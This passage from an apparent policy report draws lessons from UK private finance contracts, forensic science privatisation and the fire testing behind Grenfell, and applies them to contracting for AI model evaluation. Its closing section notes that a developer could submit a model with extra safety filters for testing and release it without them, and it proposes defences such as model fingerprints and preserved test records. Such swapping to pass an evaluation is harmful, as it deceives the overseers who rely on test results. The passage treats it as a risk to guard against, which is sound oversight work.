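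Those estimates could determine the result. For the Royal Liverpool Hospital, PFI was £3.1 million more expensive if construction took three years and £3.6 million cheaper if it took four. The team averaged the two figures, which made PFI cheaper by about £0.25 million on a cost of £435 million. Teams were supposed to test how much such assumptions affected their results, but none of the six changed its choice after doing so. They also had a reason to prefer PFI, because a project was unlikely to get public money if PFI lost the comparison.

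The Treasury withdrew the spreadsheet in December 2012 and promised a replacement the following year, but never published one. The education department eventually built its own model, which estimated tax more accurately but used the same discount rate.

### Debt that did not count

Most PFI debt stayed out of the headline measure of government debt, and the buildings did not count against departments' capital budgets. Five of the six departments that could answer the National Audit Office's question said their capital budgets would not have covered the investment without PFI. Project managers had already told Humpherson and colleagues that keeping debt off the books was one reason they used it. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the government's independent forecaster, called the result a "fiscal illusion". The state owed the money whether or not it appeared in the debt figures, and public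 bodies committed themselves to 25 or 30 years of charges even though the Treasury set their budgets at most five years ahead.

The government could have borrowed more cheaply and built PFI hospitals itself if it had been willing to show the debt in its accounts. A supporter could answer that the alternative to a PFI hospital was often no new hospital. That may well have been true for an individual trust, and an expensive hospital can be better than none, but trusts faced that choice because of the government's own budget rules.

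The Treasury's conduct under PF2 is the clearest evidence that accounting affected the deals themselves. In 2012 it considered bringing all existing PFI debt onto the government's books, but rejected the idea, partly for fear of a lower credit rating. When European statisticians tightened their guidance in 2016, the Treasury changed the standard contract to keep new deals off the books. It cut the public's share of refinancing gains from at least half to no more than a third. It also gave up a planned right to half of any unspent maintenance money. The Treasury acknowledged that these changes could moderately reduce value for money.

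### British policy after PFI

In March 2024, the UK still had 665 Private Finance Initiative (PFI) contracts, with £136 billion in charges left to pay by 2052-53. The National Audit Office's 2025 lessons include choosing how to finance projects for commercial and operational reasons, regardless of the accounting treatment, and evaluating publicly and privately financed projects in comparable ways.

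The second lesson has been hard to follow. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee asked for an evaluation of PFI's benefits in 2018. In 2021 the government's infrastructure authority told the committee that it could not draw meaningful conclusions from the data, because there was no adequate record of what the private side had done or what the public alternative would have been. In July 2025 the committee found that the Treasury still had not worked out which kinds of private finance suited which kinds of infrastructure. The committee asked for an evaluation that included the difference in borrowing costs, and for a central database of privately financed projects.

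In its reply in HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes*, the government agreed with every recommendation, but it treated the request for an evaluation as already met because the Treasury appraises each project case by case. It promised the database by May 2027, but planned to build on a list of future projects that leaves out completed ones. Such a list would help investors find work, but it could not show whether earlier deals had been worth their cost.

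Partnerships are returning in one part of the health service. NHS England's *Neighbourhood health centre guidance for regions and integrated care boards* sets out a plan for 250 local health centres by 2035, 120 of them by 2030. Some will be upgrades of existing buildings. Public capital is to pay for about 20% of new-build schemes and partnerships for the rest. *NHS* (Smyth, 2025), a health minister's written answer to Parliament, presented this as part of a policy of exploring partnerships "in very limited circumstances". Bird & Bird's *What the New Hospitals UK PPP Model Could Mean for Construction*, a law firm's briefing, notes that the model may later extend to acute hospitals.

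The new contract may avoid PFI's mistakes, but outsiders will find it hard to judge the case for it. In another answer that December, *Neighbourhood Health Centres*, Smyth (2025) said that NISTA was still leading the design of the model and that the health department did not plan to publish the business case. Five months earlier, the Public Accounts Committee had asked for business cases to go into the central database.

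### What this means for evaluation labs

Private finance costs more mainly when a government borrows a lot for a long time. An evaluation lab pays its staff as they work, and its computing equipment ages quickly. The table applies the 3% and 6% rates to three kinds of spending and assumes the equipment lasts four years.

| £100 million spent on | Repayment period | Total at 3% | Total at 6% | Extra cost of private finance |
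|---|---|---|---|---|
| A secure building | 30 years | £153m | £218m | 42% |
| Computing equipment | 4 years | £108m | £115m | 7% |
| Salaries | None | £100m | £100m | None |

Suppose a lab spends £40 million a year on staff and owns £40 million of computing equipment and a £20 million building. Financing both assets at 6% instead of 3% would add about £1.2 million a year, or a little over 2% of its costs. For a lab like this, the quality of its testing matters far more than the higher interest.

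The result depends on how a lab divides its spending. A lab that owned a large data centre would look more like a PFI hospital, at least for the land, building and power supply. The chips would need replacing several times during a 25-year contract, which is a separate problem from the interest. A lab that rents computing power avoids a long commitment, but the rent includes the cloud company's financing costs.

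A government would also be most tempted to use private finance to make its spending look lower when building a data centre. Salaries are hard to hide because they count as spending in the year the government pays them. A long contract could make an expensive building look affordable, and the government might then be tempted to add testing to the contract. Counting the full commitment as public debt from the start would remove that incentive.

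PFI ran for about 25 years without producing the data needed to judge it. Governments that use both public and private evaluation labs could avoid this by paying both kinds of lab to run some of the same tests, and recording the staff time and computing each lab used and the dangers it found.

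## What happens when a long contract has to change?

Bidders for a public contract compete until the government signs. Afterwards, the winner has the building, the trained staff and the knowledge of how the parts work together. If the government later needs something different, the winner is often the only company that can supply it soon, so it can charge a high price. Contract rigidity is the cost and delay of changing a provider's obligations after signing.

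Suppose a change is worth £5 million to the government and costs the provider £1 million. If several companies had bid to supply it, the price would have been close to £1 million. Replacing the provider now would cost £3 million, on top of the £1 million its successor would charge, so the government would pay the existing provider up to £4 million. If the two sides settle halfway between £1 million and £4 million, the price is £2.5 million. If replacing the provider cost only £500,000, the same split would give a price of £1.25 million. A government that can replace its provider at low cost therefore pays less for changes, even when it can't foresee which ones it will need.

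A long contract can be as hard to change when the buyer needs less as when it needs more. In its 2018 review of PFI, the National Audit Office reported that Liverpool's council was paying about £4 million a year for a school that stood empty but still had debt on the building.

### How often governments renegotiate

The largest body of evidence comes from Latin America and the Caribbean, where governments in the 1980s and 1990s gave private companies concessions to run services such as water and toll roads, usually for 15 to 30 years. Guasch (2004), in *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions*, examined more than 1,000 of these concessions and found that the parties had renegotiated 30%. The count included only significant changes that the contract had not provided for, so it excluded scheduled price reviews. The share was 74% in water and sanitation and 55% in transport, but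 only about 10% in electricity. Governments could usually turn to other suppliers in energy and telecommunications, which weakened the companies' bargaining position.

Renegotiation came early, after 2.2 years on average. The company asked for it in 61% of cases, the government in 26%, and both together in the rest. Users tended to lose, because charges rose after 62% of renegotiations and fell after 19%, and in 69% the company got more time to make investments it had promised.

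Competitive bidding did not prevent renegotiation. Outside telecommunications, the parties renegotiated 46% of the contracts that governments had awarded through bidding, against 8% of those they had negotiated directly with one company. Guasch's explanation is that a company negotiating alone got generous terms at the start and had little reason to reopen them. A bidder who expected to renegotiate could offer a low price, win, and recover the money later. The company best at renegotiating then wins the auction, even if it is not the most efficient.

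Renegotiation was much rarer where a regulatory body existed (17%) than where none did (61%), and rarer when the contract set performance indicators (18%) than when it required particular investments (70%). These comparisons don't adjust for other differences between contracts, and investment requirements may have been most common in sectors where renegotiation was frequent for other reasons. Currency crises in countries such as Mexico and Brazil also hurt companies that earned local currency but owed dollars, so the rates may not carry over to a British or American testing contract. Guasch thought some renegotiation was desirable because no contract covers everything, and wanted better concessions rather than a return to state companies.

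### Rigidity as a safeguard

The economists Marian Moszoro and Pablo Spiller explain rigid public contracts more favourably. An official who quietly relaxes a contract may have a good reason, but a rival company or an opposing politician can call it favouritism. Detailed rules and written amendments give the official a defence. *Political contestability and public contract rigidity* adds that rigid terms protect the contractor from a government that tries to change the deal unfairly.

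Moszoro, Spiller and Stolorz used automated text analysis in *Rigidity of Public Contracts* to compare public and private contracts. The public contracts were longer and had more rigid clauses. They were also more rigid where political competition was stronger, and became more so as elections approached. Habit alone would not explain that timing, but it is only indirect evidence of what officials fear. According to a note from SIOE, a society of economists who study institutions, small local governments face fewer challenges and can use more flexible contracts, but with a higher risk of corruption.

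Some of the renegotiations counted in Latin America may therefore be changes of a kind that private partners often make informally. A government has to write an amendment, which researchers can later count. But this requirement does not explain why charges rose three times as often as they fell.

Few organisations can test frontier AI models, so changes to a testing contract would easily draw accusations of favouritism. If officials could make these changes by email, the tests would keep up with the models, but a rejected bidder could reasonably ask who had benefited. Publishing each change with the reasons for it would preserve some of the protection against favouritism without fixing every test in advance.

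### The National Physical Laboratory

The National Physical Laboratory at Teddington maintains Britain's standards for measuring time, length and mass. By the 1990s its buildings were so run-down that they threatened the quality of its research. In July 1998 the Department of Trade and Industry signed a 25-year PFI contract with Laser, a special-purpose company owned equally by the outsourcing firm Serco and the builder John Laing. Laser was to build 16 linked modules with more than 400 laboratories for about £96 million, and the department would pay £11.5 million a year once they were ready. The National Audit Office's *The Termination of the PFI Contract for the National Physical Laboratory* (2006) attributes the contract's collapse to the deficient design of the buildings.

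The department specified the conditions it wanted inside the laboratories and left the design to Laser. The temperature had to stay within 0.1°C of the target in 29 of them. Laing's construction company built a mock-up of one such room and took readings at about 750 points. Only 17% passed in the worst arrangement. The best arrangement reached 98%, but only with every source of heat switched off, including the lights. Eight laboratories also had strict limits on noise too low for people to hear. Seven of those eight had to meet the temperature requirement too, and Laser concluded that the air conditioning needed to control the temperature made the noise limits unattainable.

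The department thought it was asking for something ordinary. According to the *Select Committee on Public Accounts Fifteenth Report*, the specification assumed that the new facilities would replicate conditions in the existing ones. The department mainly wanted those conditions to hold more reliably and across more space.

The department's advisers doubted the design before the contract was signed. They suggested asking the bidders to develop plans for a single laboratory, but the department did not follow this up. Only Laser and one other bidder remained, and the other bid was so poor that the department had little leverage over Laser. Laser's price rose by 25% between its selection and the signing, though extra facilities accounted for about 40% of the increase. The department also avoided imposing its own design. Doing so would have taken back a risk it was paying Laser to bear, and might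 have brought the buildings onto its balance sheet.

For similar reasons, the department tried to freeze its requirements during construction. The scientists' needs were changing, but Laser could have blamed each change for the delays. The National Audit Office considered the freeze prudent in the circumstances, although changes usually cost less when made early than after the builders have finished. Transferring the risk had made the contract more rigid, because the department could not update its requirements without weakening its legal position.

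By September 2001 Laser had paid the construction company £76 million of the £82 million fixed price, but only nine of the 16 modules were complete. Finishing the rest would cost about £45 million, and the company could earn only £6 million more. John Laing threatened to abandon the project. Laser then released the construction company from its duty to meet the department's specification, without the department's consent, and had to solve the remaining problems itself.

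The department considered ending the contract at least three times, but its lawyers warned that Laser might claim damages. In July 2004 Laser, almost out of money, proposed a negotiated end. That December the two sides agreed on a payment of £75 million to Laser, which passed all of it to its lenders. The government told Parliament that the project had run into technical difficulties, which had raised costs until they threatened its viability (Hansard, 2004).

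| Who lost | Reported loss |
|---|---|
| John Laing and its construction company | £67m |
| Their subcontractors | £12m |
| Lenders | £18m |
| Laser's shareholders | £4m |

The department had invested about £122 million in buildings that its valuers said were worth £85 million, and it expected to spend another £18 million finishing them. The Public Accounts Committee found that the project was five to six years late.

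The National Audit Office concluded that the contract had protected taxpayers from the worst of the cost. *Science, standards and infrastructure provision through the PFI*, an academic study of the case, treats the collapse as evidence of fundamental weaknesses in PFI. Both judgements are defensible, because the private side absorbed most of the financial loss but the contract's purpose was to provide laboratories. Research continued only because the new buildings stood on a little-used part of the site and the scientists could stay in the old ones. An AI evaluation lab facing a similar collapse after giving up its old computers would have had to make concessions to its contractor or stop testing.

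Serco had run the laboratory's science since 1995 under a separate five-year contract. The department had considered adding the science to the PFI deal, but decided that nobody could specify scientific requirements 25 years ahead and chose a series of shorter contracts instead. Serco ran the laboratory until the end of 2014, outlasting Laser by a decade. The government then took ownership of the operating company and brought in the universities of Strathclyde and Surrey as partners. Ministers wanted closer academic links, so the change is not evidence that Serco had run the science badly. The government replaced Serco by letting its contract expire, whereas getting out of the building contract took years of dispute and £75 million.

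### Why the Treasury stopped using PFI for information technology

In July 2003 the Treasury announced that it would no longer use PFI for information technology. Technology and requirements changed too quickly for departments to define their long-term needs. The systems were also so closely tied to a department's other work that it was hard to say where the supplier's responsibility ended, which made it hard to transfer risk. And most of the money went on running and updating systems, so there was less upfront investment for private lenders to finance and monitor.

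Libra, a computer system for magistrates' courts in England and Wales, had already run into these problems. In December 1998 the government signed a PFI contract worth £184 million with the computer company ICL, the only remaining bidder. ICL had underpriced the work and asked for more money. In May 2000 the government agreed to a longer contract worth £319 million.

Dropping private finance did not solve the problem of change, because any long contract for a fast-changing system can break down when it has to be revised. The National Health Service signed large conventional contracts for new computer systems from 2003 onwards. In 2008 its talks with Fujitsu about revising one of them failed, the contract ended, and the two sides spent years in a legal dispute.

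The Treasury's reasons apply closely to AI evaluation, where responsibility is especially hard to divide. If an evaluator misses a dangerous capability, it can say that the developer restricted its access or that the government chose the wrong tests, and either may be true.

### Ten doublings in three years

AI changes faster than the systems the Treasury was worried about. METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would double ten times during a three-year contract, roughly a thousandfold increase.

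| Period | Doublings at 3.6 months each | Increase in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| One-year contract | 3.3 | 10 times |
| Average wait before renegotiation in Latin America (2.2 years) | 7.3 | 160 times |
| Three-year contract | 10 | 1,000 times |
| Serco's first science contract (five years) | 16.7 | 100,000 times |

These multiples assume that the trend continues, and the later ones shouldn't be read as forecasts. A thousandfold longer horizon also doesn't mean a thousandfold greater ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that equal multiples of time are not equal steps in difficulty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for the models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

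The doubling time looks more reliable than the exact horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people take on each task and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Certain errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Even if each doubling took 10% longer, a three-year contract would still span nine doublings, and an evaluator working to the original specification would be running tests that every new model passed.

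Replacing the tests is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers a set of 50 new tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Having two specialists attempt each task would take more than 3,200 hours and could easily cost over $1 million, not counting design work. METR had already measured horizons of up to 27 hours in November 2026. At the pace METR reported, that horizon would pass 32 hours in about a month. A contractor on a fixed price would lose money by keeping its tests current, so it would either ask for more money or let the tests go out of date.

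### What flexible contracts cost

Short contracts are the simplest remedy. A government that dislikes its evaluator's work can choose another after a year, but an evaluator with a one-year contract has little reason to train specialists or build tests whose benefits come later. Competitions also take time. The National Physical Laboratory deal took almost two years from advertisement to signature, long enough for more than six doublings. One-year contracts make sense only if the government can award the next one in weeks.

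A break clause lets the government leave a longer contract early without proving that the provider has failed. One would have helped the department at Teddington, which stayed in its contract because it feared losing a legal argument about default. The provider will want payment for the risk that the government leaves early. Suppose it buys £12 million of computing equipment and expects to recover the cost evenly over four years. If the government leaves after two years, the provider still has £6 million to recover, so a bidder that expects a one-in-three chance of this will add about £2 million to its price. The government can instead promise to pay the £6 million if it leaves, or own the equipment itself. Leaving early costs less when a contract pays mainly for staff rather than buildings, so break clauses suit testing better than they suit a data centre.

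Under a framework agreement, the government approves several suppliers and settles the general terms, then invites them to compete for each job as it arises. This keeps alternatives available, and experience with electricity and telecommunications in Latin America suggests that is important. But a place on the framework does not guarantee any work, so a small evaluator may be unwilling to hire scarce experts or build a secure testing room. A new company may also have to wait years for the list to reopen. Paying each supplier a modest retainer would help, though the government would be paying for some idle time.

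A government could also pay for capacity, such as 20 testers and a fixed amount of computing power for two years, and decide month by month what they should test. It could then change priorities by instructing the provider instead of amending the contract. But the provider would get paid whether or not its testers found anything, and the government would have to know what to ask for. Splitting the capacity between two providers would let the government compare their work.

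Setting outcomes instead of methods leaves the provider free to adapt, and the Latin American figures appear to support this approach. But the Teddington laboratories failed even though the specification described outcomes and Laser chose the methods. The National Audit Office recommended that bidders for technically difficult work show they can meet the requirement, for example by building a prototype. Bidders for AI testing could show this by evaluating models with known weaknesses. Specifying outcomes still suits a data centre better than the testing itself, because a buyer of testing may not notice what the evaluator missed.

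The most practical arrangement for testing is probably a one- or two-year contract for capacity, with a break clause and at least one other approved supplier. It would cost more per test than a long fixed-price deal, but only until the first important change, which in AI could come within months.

### The buyer's own staff and rules

A flexible contract leaves more decisions to the people managing it. At Teddington the department kept experienced staff on the project after signing, and the National Audit Office credited this with helping when problems emerged. The department still spent nearly £9 million on outside advisers before the contract ended. The most expensive was HDR, an engineering firm that had designed systems with even tighter temperature control for the laboratory's American counterpart. The department hired HDR in 1999, after construction had begun. A year earlier it had offered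 to take Laser's designers to see the American laboratories and meet HDR, but they did not go.

Many public buyers have been less well prepared. Local Government Lawyer's *NAO urges consideration of alternatives after warning PFI may no longer suitable* reports the audit office's finding that authorities were not specifying the essential cost and operating data they required. The audit office's 2020 report on expiring contracts also warned that authorities risked underestimating the time and skills needed to take their buildings back. In AI evaluation, the evaluator would instead hand over test sets, software and full records of past tests. A government should receive these throughout the contract. If it waits until the end, the outgoing evaluator can charge for them, and without them a successor cannot repeat the old tests on new models.

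Moving the work into government still leaves some rigidity, because public employers have their own rules. A private company can hire whom it likes and tell them what to do, whereas the SIOE note points out that regulated hiring and fixed lists of duties constrain officials. A public lab also buys its chips and cloud services under procurement law. At Teddington, that law meant the department could not add bidders to a weak competition without effectively starting again. British law also limits how much an authority can change a contract without holding a new competition.

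A public lab can move its existing testers from biology to cybersecurity without negotiating a price. But if it has no cybersecurity specialists, a contractor may be able to hire them months sooner than the lab could.

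## Who answers for failure when testing is privatised?

When a government buys a service from a company, it can't hold anyone responsible for a failure it doesn't know about. Under the UK's Private Finance Initiative (PFI), the special purpose vehicle set up to deliver a project reported on its own performance and lost money for each fault it admitted.

Suppose each reported fault costs the vehicle £1,000, and the authority finds one in ten hidden faults. Over ten faults, an honest vehicle loses £10,000. A vehicle that hides all ten loses £1,000 for the one found, plus any penalty for hiding it. The penalty must therefore exceed £9,000 for honesty to cost less. If the authority found half the hidden faults, a penalty of just over £1,000 for each one found would be enough. Self-reporting works much better when the buyer also inspects, and the same is true for an AI evaluator that reports on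 the quality of its own tests.

Outsiders could check even less, because some of the figures were confidential, including the education department's cost assumptions for its PF2 schools.

### Carillion's unfinished hospitals

Carillion, a British construction and outsourcing company, went into liquidation on 15 January 2018. It was building two PFI hospitals, the Midland Metropolitan in Sandwell and the Royal Liverpool, and both were about a year late. The National Audit Office (2018) reported that Carillion faced estimated losses in 2017 of £83 million on the Liverpool hospital and £48 million on the Sandwell one. The government had been monitoring the company as a strategic supplier, but its plans for a collapse concentrated on the public services Carillion ran rather than on its building sites.

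The hospital trusts relied on the special purpose vehicles to deliver a sound design, and the vehicles in turn relied on Carillion. Technical advisers tracked progress for the investors but gave no assurance about the design. After Carillion collapsed, the Liverpool vehicle hired the engineering consultants Arup, who found that the structure needed major strengthening, which would mean stripping new fittings, pipes and wiring out of three floors. Some of those involved thought Carillion might have bid too little to meet the specification, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the rescue of Carillion’s PFI hospital contracts* (2020). The auditors did not examine Carillion's design process, and they had to rely on public bodies for information because many of the private companies were in liquidation or had lost their contracts.

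Each vehicle was supposed to replace Carillion and continue the work, but neither had enough money. The government could not find new private investors because none would accept the risk of hidden defects in Carillion's work. It ended both contracts and paid for the hospitals itself. Balfour Beatty, the only viable bidder, took over at Sandwell. Laing O'Rourke managed the work at Liverpool for a fee, with no contractual incentive to control costs. Major work stopped for 22 months at Sandwell and 18 months at Liverpool.

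| National Audit Office forecasts, January 2020 | Midland Metropolitan | Royal Liverpool |
|---|---|---|
| Construction cost in the original business case | £350m | £350m |
| Expected construction cost | £663m | £724m |
| Public sector's total cost to build and run | £709m (up 3%) | £739m (down 1%) |
| Private sector's losses | £279m | £324m |
| Expected delay | 3 years 9 months | More than 5 years |

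Investors, their insurers and Carillion paid for most of the failure, as they were meant to under PFI. Construction costs nearly doubled, but the public's expected total cost across the two hospitals rose by only 1%, because the government took over part-built hospitals and repaid little of what investors had put in. These totals aren't adjusted for the timing of payments. The public now had to pay for construction as it happened instead of over 30 years, so the comparison would look less favourable after that adjustment. Carillion could also have collapsed during an ordinary public contract, and taxpayers might then have paid for much more of the overrun.

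PFI did make the recovery harder. The Sandwell trust proposed rescuing the project company with public money, which it believed could have completed the hospital 18 months sooner. Government departments refused because they wanted investors to bear their losses and feared that a bailout could add all of the government's PFI debt to the national debt.

At Liverpool, the contract entitled lenders to compensation that shrank as the estimated cost of finishing the hospital grew. The government paid them £42 million, based on a £117 million estimate from the project company, the lenders and their advisers. Four months later, after further work on the site, the trust's own estimate was £164 million, at which the lenders would have received nothing. By 2020 the figure was £293 million. The government had settled quickly because the trust put the cost of delay at more than £2 million a month, but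 it had relied on people who stood to gain from a low estimate and had no independent estimate to check theirs against.

### Why the Forensic Science Service closed

Forensic science resembles AI evaluation more closely than hospital building does, because the police are buying a scientific judgement that they can't easily check. For decades the Forensic Science Service (FSS), a government body, did most of this work in England and Wales. Its research was respected, but it often had backlogs. The Westminster Commission on Forensic Science, an inquiry launched by a cross-party group of parliamentarians, reports in *Forensic Science in England and Wales* (2025) that a parliamentary committee found poor management and very low morale at the FSS in 1989, and that FSS scientists privately complained during the 1990s of pressure to put speed before quality.

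In 1991 the government made the FSS charge for its work and let police forces buy from competitors. It turned the service into a government-owned company in 2005, and in December 2010 it announced that it would close the company, which still had about 60% of the market.

The Home Office's *The Forensic Science Service* (2011) gives the official reasons for closing the FSS. The service had inherited high costs from its time as a government agency and had lost market share in every tender. It was losing about £2 million a month and would have gone into administration in early 2011 without government money. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee put more blame on the police, who were doing more forensic work themselves, and on purchasing rules that had driven down prices. UK Parliament's *MPs criticise government plans for Forensic Science Service closure* (2011) adds that the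 Home Office had left its own chief scientific adviser out of the decision. The committee also objected that the £2 million figure ignored savings the FSS expected from restructuring.

The Home Office replied that police laboratories had had very little effect on the market. Police spending figures partly support this claim. Between 2005 and 2010, spending on outside laboratories fell by £52 million, from £190 million to £138 million, while spending on in-house work rose by about £16 million. Most of the fall therefore came from lower total spending, and in-house laboratories explain less than a third of it unless the police could do the work far more cheaply than outside laboratories.

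The FSS closed in March 2012. The closure cost an estimated £78 million, equal to 39 months of the losses the Home Office had cited. Public ownership had not protected the company. The state owned it until it closed, but expected it to survive on fees from customers who were cutting their budgets.

### The market that replaced it

Competition had worked well at first. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, private laboratories brought lower prices, faster results and new methods, and helped solve old murder cases such as that of Stephen Lawrence. But police spending on outside laboratories fell by 40% between 2010 and 2016. Cellmark, one of the three large firms left, told a House of Lords inquiry that prices had fallen by 30% to 40% over six or seven years.

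The government could not see how weak the market was becoming. The National Audit Office's *The Home Office's oversight of forensic services* (2014) estimated that adding up police forces' outside spending for a single year would mean consulting 372 documents. Two official sources gave totals of £80 million and £91 million for the same year. Police forces that bought outside the national purchasing scheme could tell their suppliers not to share data with the Home Office. The Home Office had the power to demand figures from the police but chose not to use it.

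In January 2018 another of the large firms, Key Forensic Services, almost collapsed. Its administrators warned that liquidation could lock away or destroy evidence in thousands of court cases. The police paid to keep it open for three months while it finished outstanding work, and the Mayor of London's office lent £1.8 million. A private company then bought it.

The forensic provider Cellmark got into financial distress in 2024, and its rival Eurofins bought it that August. Mark Pearse, a Eurofins director, said in the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2025) that police officials had put the cost of an unmanaged closure at about £30 million. The competition authority allowed the purchase because it expected Cellmark to leave the market anyway and found no buyer that would have harmed competition less. Eurofins now provides more than 80% of outside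 forensic services.

### Randox and the police laboratories

The market's best-known quality failure involved Randox, a laboratory that tested blood and other samples for drugs. In 2017 the Forensic Science Regulator, Gillian Tully, said data manipulation there could affect 10,000 criminal cases. In 2018 the UK House of Commons science committee examined how the manipulation had escaped notice. Randox held the standard laboratory accreditation, but the usual quality checks had not uncovered the malpractice. It lacked a further accreditation to the regulator's own codes, which required laboratories to separate responsibilities among staff. Tully expected retesting to take two to three years. Some results could never be checked because traces of cannabis in blood break down, so a sample once above the legal limit might fall below it when retested.

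Some of the staff involved had previously worked at Trimega, another laboratory, whose failings a family court had criticised. Nobody had passed that criticism to an oversight body. A public laboratory could also have hired these people without knowing this, and auditors who mainly checked procedures could have missed concealed manipulation there too.

The police laboratories were further behind on accreditation than the large private ones. Only 17 of 46 police providers had any accreditation for digital forensics when the October 2017 deadline passed, whereas Tully described the large firms as "extremely compliant". Those firms said accreditation added 15% to 20% to their costs. Some lost contracts to cheaper laboratories that had not paid for it, so buyers rewarded laboratories for spending less on quality.

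Tully could do little about this. In 2011, Members of Parliament had asked for the regulator to have legal powers of enforcement, but those powers did not take effect until October 2023. The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Collapsing forensic science system is a national scandal in the making* (2026) raises the concern that a regulator might still hesitate to use them against Eurofins, since the police would have almost nowhere else to send their samples.

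None of the main inquiries has called for a return to the FSS. UK Parliament's *Forensic science and the criminal justice system*, the report of a 2019 Lords inquiry, found the quality and delivery of forensic science inadequate and blamed budget cuts, reorganisation and a lack of government leadership. The inquiry regretted the loss of the FSS but heard no convincing argument for reviving it. The Westminster Commission also preferred a healthy competitive market, though one of its chairs, Angela Gallop, was known for setting up and running forensic laboratories. In 2026 the Lords committee asked for a national institute to oversee practice and research. Ministers had by then proposed a national forensic service as part of police reform, but Mountford Chambers, a group of barristers, called the government's response to the committee lacklustre.

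Pearse argued that funding matters more than ownership, because a public laboratory has to pay for the same scientists and equipment. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the record in digital forensics supports him. The police do most of that work themselves and have a backlog of more than 20,000 devices. Pearse also said that Eurofins had developed a method that raised the success rate for recovering DNA from fired ammunition from 4% to 54%. Hart and colleagues' model predicts this kind of innovation from private owners.

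Low prices and weak regulation explain more of the decline than private ownership does. Private ownership also added the danger that a laboratory would run out of money and its records and staff would be lost. The state could have removed that danger by funding a public laboratory properly, but it had already declined to do so for the FSS.

### Fire testing before Grenfell

The Building Research Establishment (BRE) began as a government agency and developed Britain's large-scale fire test for cladding, the outer covering of a building. The government privatised BRE in 1997, and for many years it was the only organisation in the country that could carry out the test. In June 2017 a fire spread up the cladding of Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats, and killed 72 people. The public inquiry published its final report in September 2024, and The Construction Index's *Grenfell report exposes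 BRE post privatisation failings* reproduces the inquiry's conclusions about BRE.

Manufacturers chose what to send for testing, and BRE did not properly check that the materials matched the drawings. In February 2014 a system made by Celotex, an insulation company, failed a test. The Inquiry found that the manager of BRE's testing hall then advised Celotex on how to improve it, though he denied this. For a second test that May, Celotex added fire-resistant magnesium oxide boards, which the test report did not mention. The Inquiry found that the manager knew about the boards. BRE had never trained him in independence or impartiality.

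BRE had been accommodating to another insulation company, Kingspan, in 2007. Its staff told Kingspan privately that the insulation had kept burning after the test flame went out, but at Kingspan's request they reported only that the whole system had not met the criteria. The Inquiry also criticised a senior BRE employee for putting BRE's status and commercial position ahead of public safety in 2014, when she learned that an industry group planned to discuss combustible insulation on tall buildings.

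The Inquiry called BRE's reports on real fires for the government superficial at best. BRE repeatedly concluded, without a proper basis, that the regulations worked, partly because the government had limited the money, time and terms of its contracts, particularly after 2012. In 2001 BRE had tested aluminium panels with polyethylene cores, the type later used on Grenfell Tower, but did not make the danger clear to the responsible department, which had no scientific advisers of its own on fire safety.

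The Inquiry also blamed the government directly. The panels had burned violently in the 2001 test, but the government kept the results confidential and did not tighten the rules. By 2016 the department was well aware of the risks of combustible cladding and still failed to act. Officials had enough information to act, although a more candid BRE would have helped.

Some of BRE's failures also predate its privatisation. In 1991, a fire at Knowsley Heights, a tower block near Liverpool, showed that small-scale tests could not predict how cladding would burn. BRE recognised this while it was still a government agency. The Inquiry found no sign that BRE told the department, and judged BRE's report on the fire inadequate. A public BRE that depended on fees from manufacturers would have had similar reasons to please them, and might have trained its staff just as badly.

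Privatisation still made matters worse, because it gave BRE a commercial position to protect and because the government sold its main source of fire expertise without keeping enough scientists to question what it bought. Keeping those scientists would have cost little compared with keeping all of BRE.

Housing Today's *Construction's day of reckoning as Grenfell Inquiry finds severe failings across industry* reports that the Inquiry recommended a single construction regulator answerable to one minister. The Inquiry also recommended a chief construction adviser with a budget and staff. In February 2025 the government agreed to create the regulator but decided that it should not test and certify products itself, because that would create a conflict of interest. BRE said it would review the findings and work with the government on the new testing regime.

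### Safeguards for AI evaluation

The government should have a legal right to an AI evaluator's full test records, including failed runs, the computing power used and any advice the evaluator gave the developer. A final report can be accurate and still leave out what matters, as Kingspan's did. The evaluator should also record exactly what it tested. A developer could repeat Celotex's trick by submitting a model with extra safety filters and releasing it without them. One protection is a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. The record would also have to cover the filters and standing instructions, because a developer can change a model's behaviour without changing its files.

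The public should normally be able to read the test results. Some results will have to wait until developers have fixed a weakness, and a few may be too dangerous to publish. Neither the developer nor a minister embarrassed by the results should decide which ones to withhold. An independent auditor with access to the whole record could review each decision to withhold.

Accreditation should apply to public and private evaluators alike, so that nobody can win work by skipping it. Inspectors should avoid a fixed routine and check conclusions against raw data, as Britain's accreditation service planned to do after Randox. They should also be able to fine an evaluator, make it repeat tests at its own expense, or suspend it from one type of work. A regulator that can only withdraw a licence will hesitate to do so when only one evaluator can test for a particular danger.

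A threat to punish a provider is more credible when someone else can take over its work. The government can keep a provider of last resort ready to do this if a private provider fails or loses its licence. The market is unlikely to supply one. The Westminster Commission reported that a 10% fall in demand would push Eurofins' forensic business into loss and that the business could not afford spare capacity. A public laboratory such as UK AISI could take the role in Britain, but only if it regularly carried out some of the same tests, held copies of the others and already had access to the developers' models. Its budget would have to cover staff who are not fully busy in a normal month, and a finance ministry looking for savings would be tempted to cut them.

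Carillion's successors would not accept responsibility for work they had not done, and a new AI evaluator would be just as reluctant to vouch for a failed evaluator's results. It would need to repeat at least some of the tests, which is possible only if the original models still exist. A model's files don't decay as cannabis in a blood sample does, but a company can delete them. Developers should therefore have to preserve every version that an evaluator has tested for as long as people use it, and for some years afterwards.

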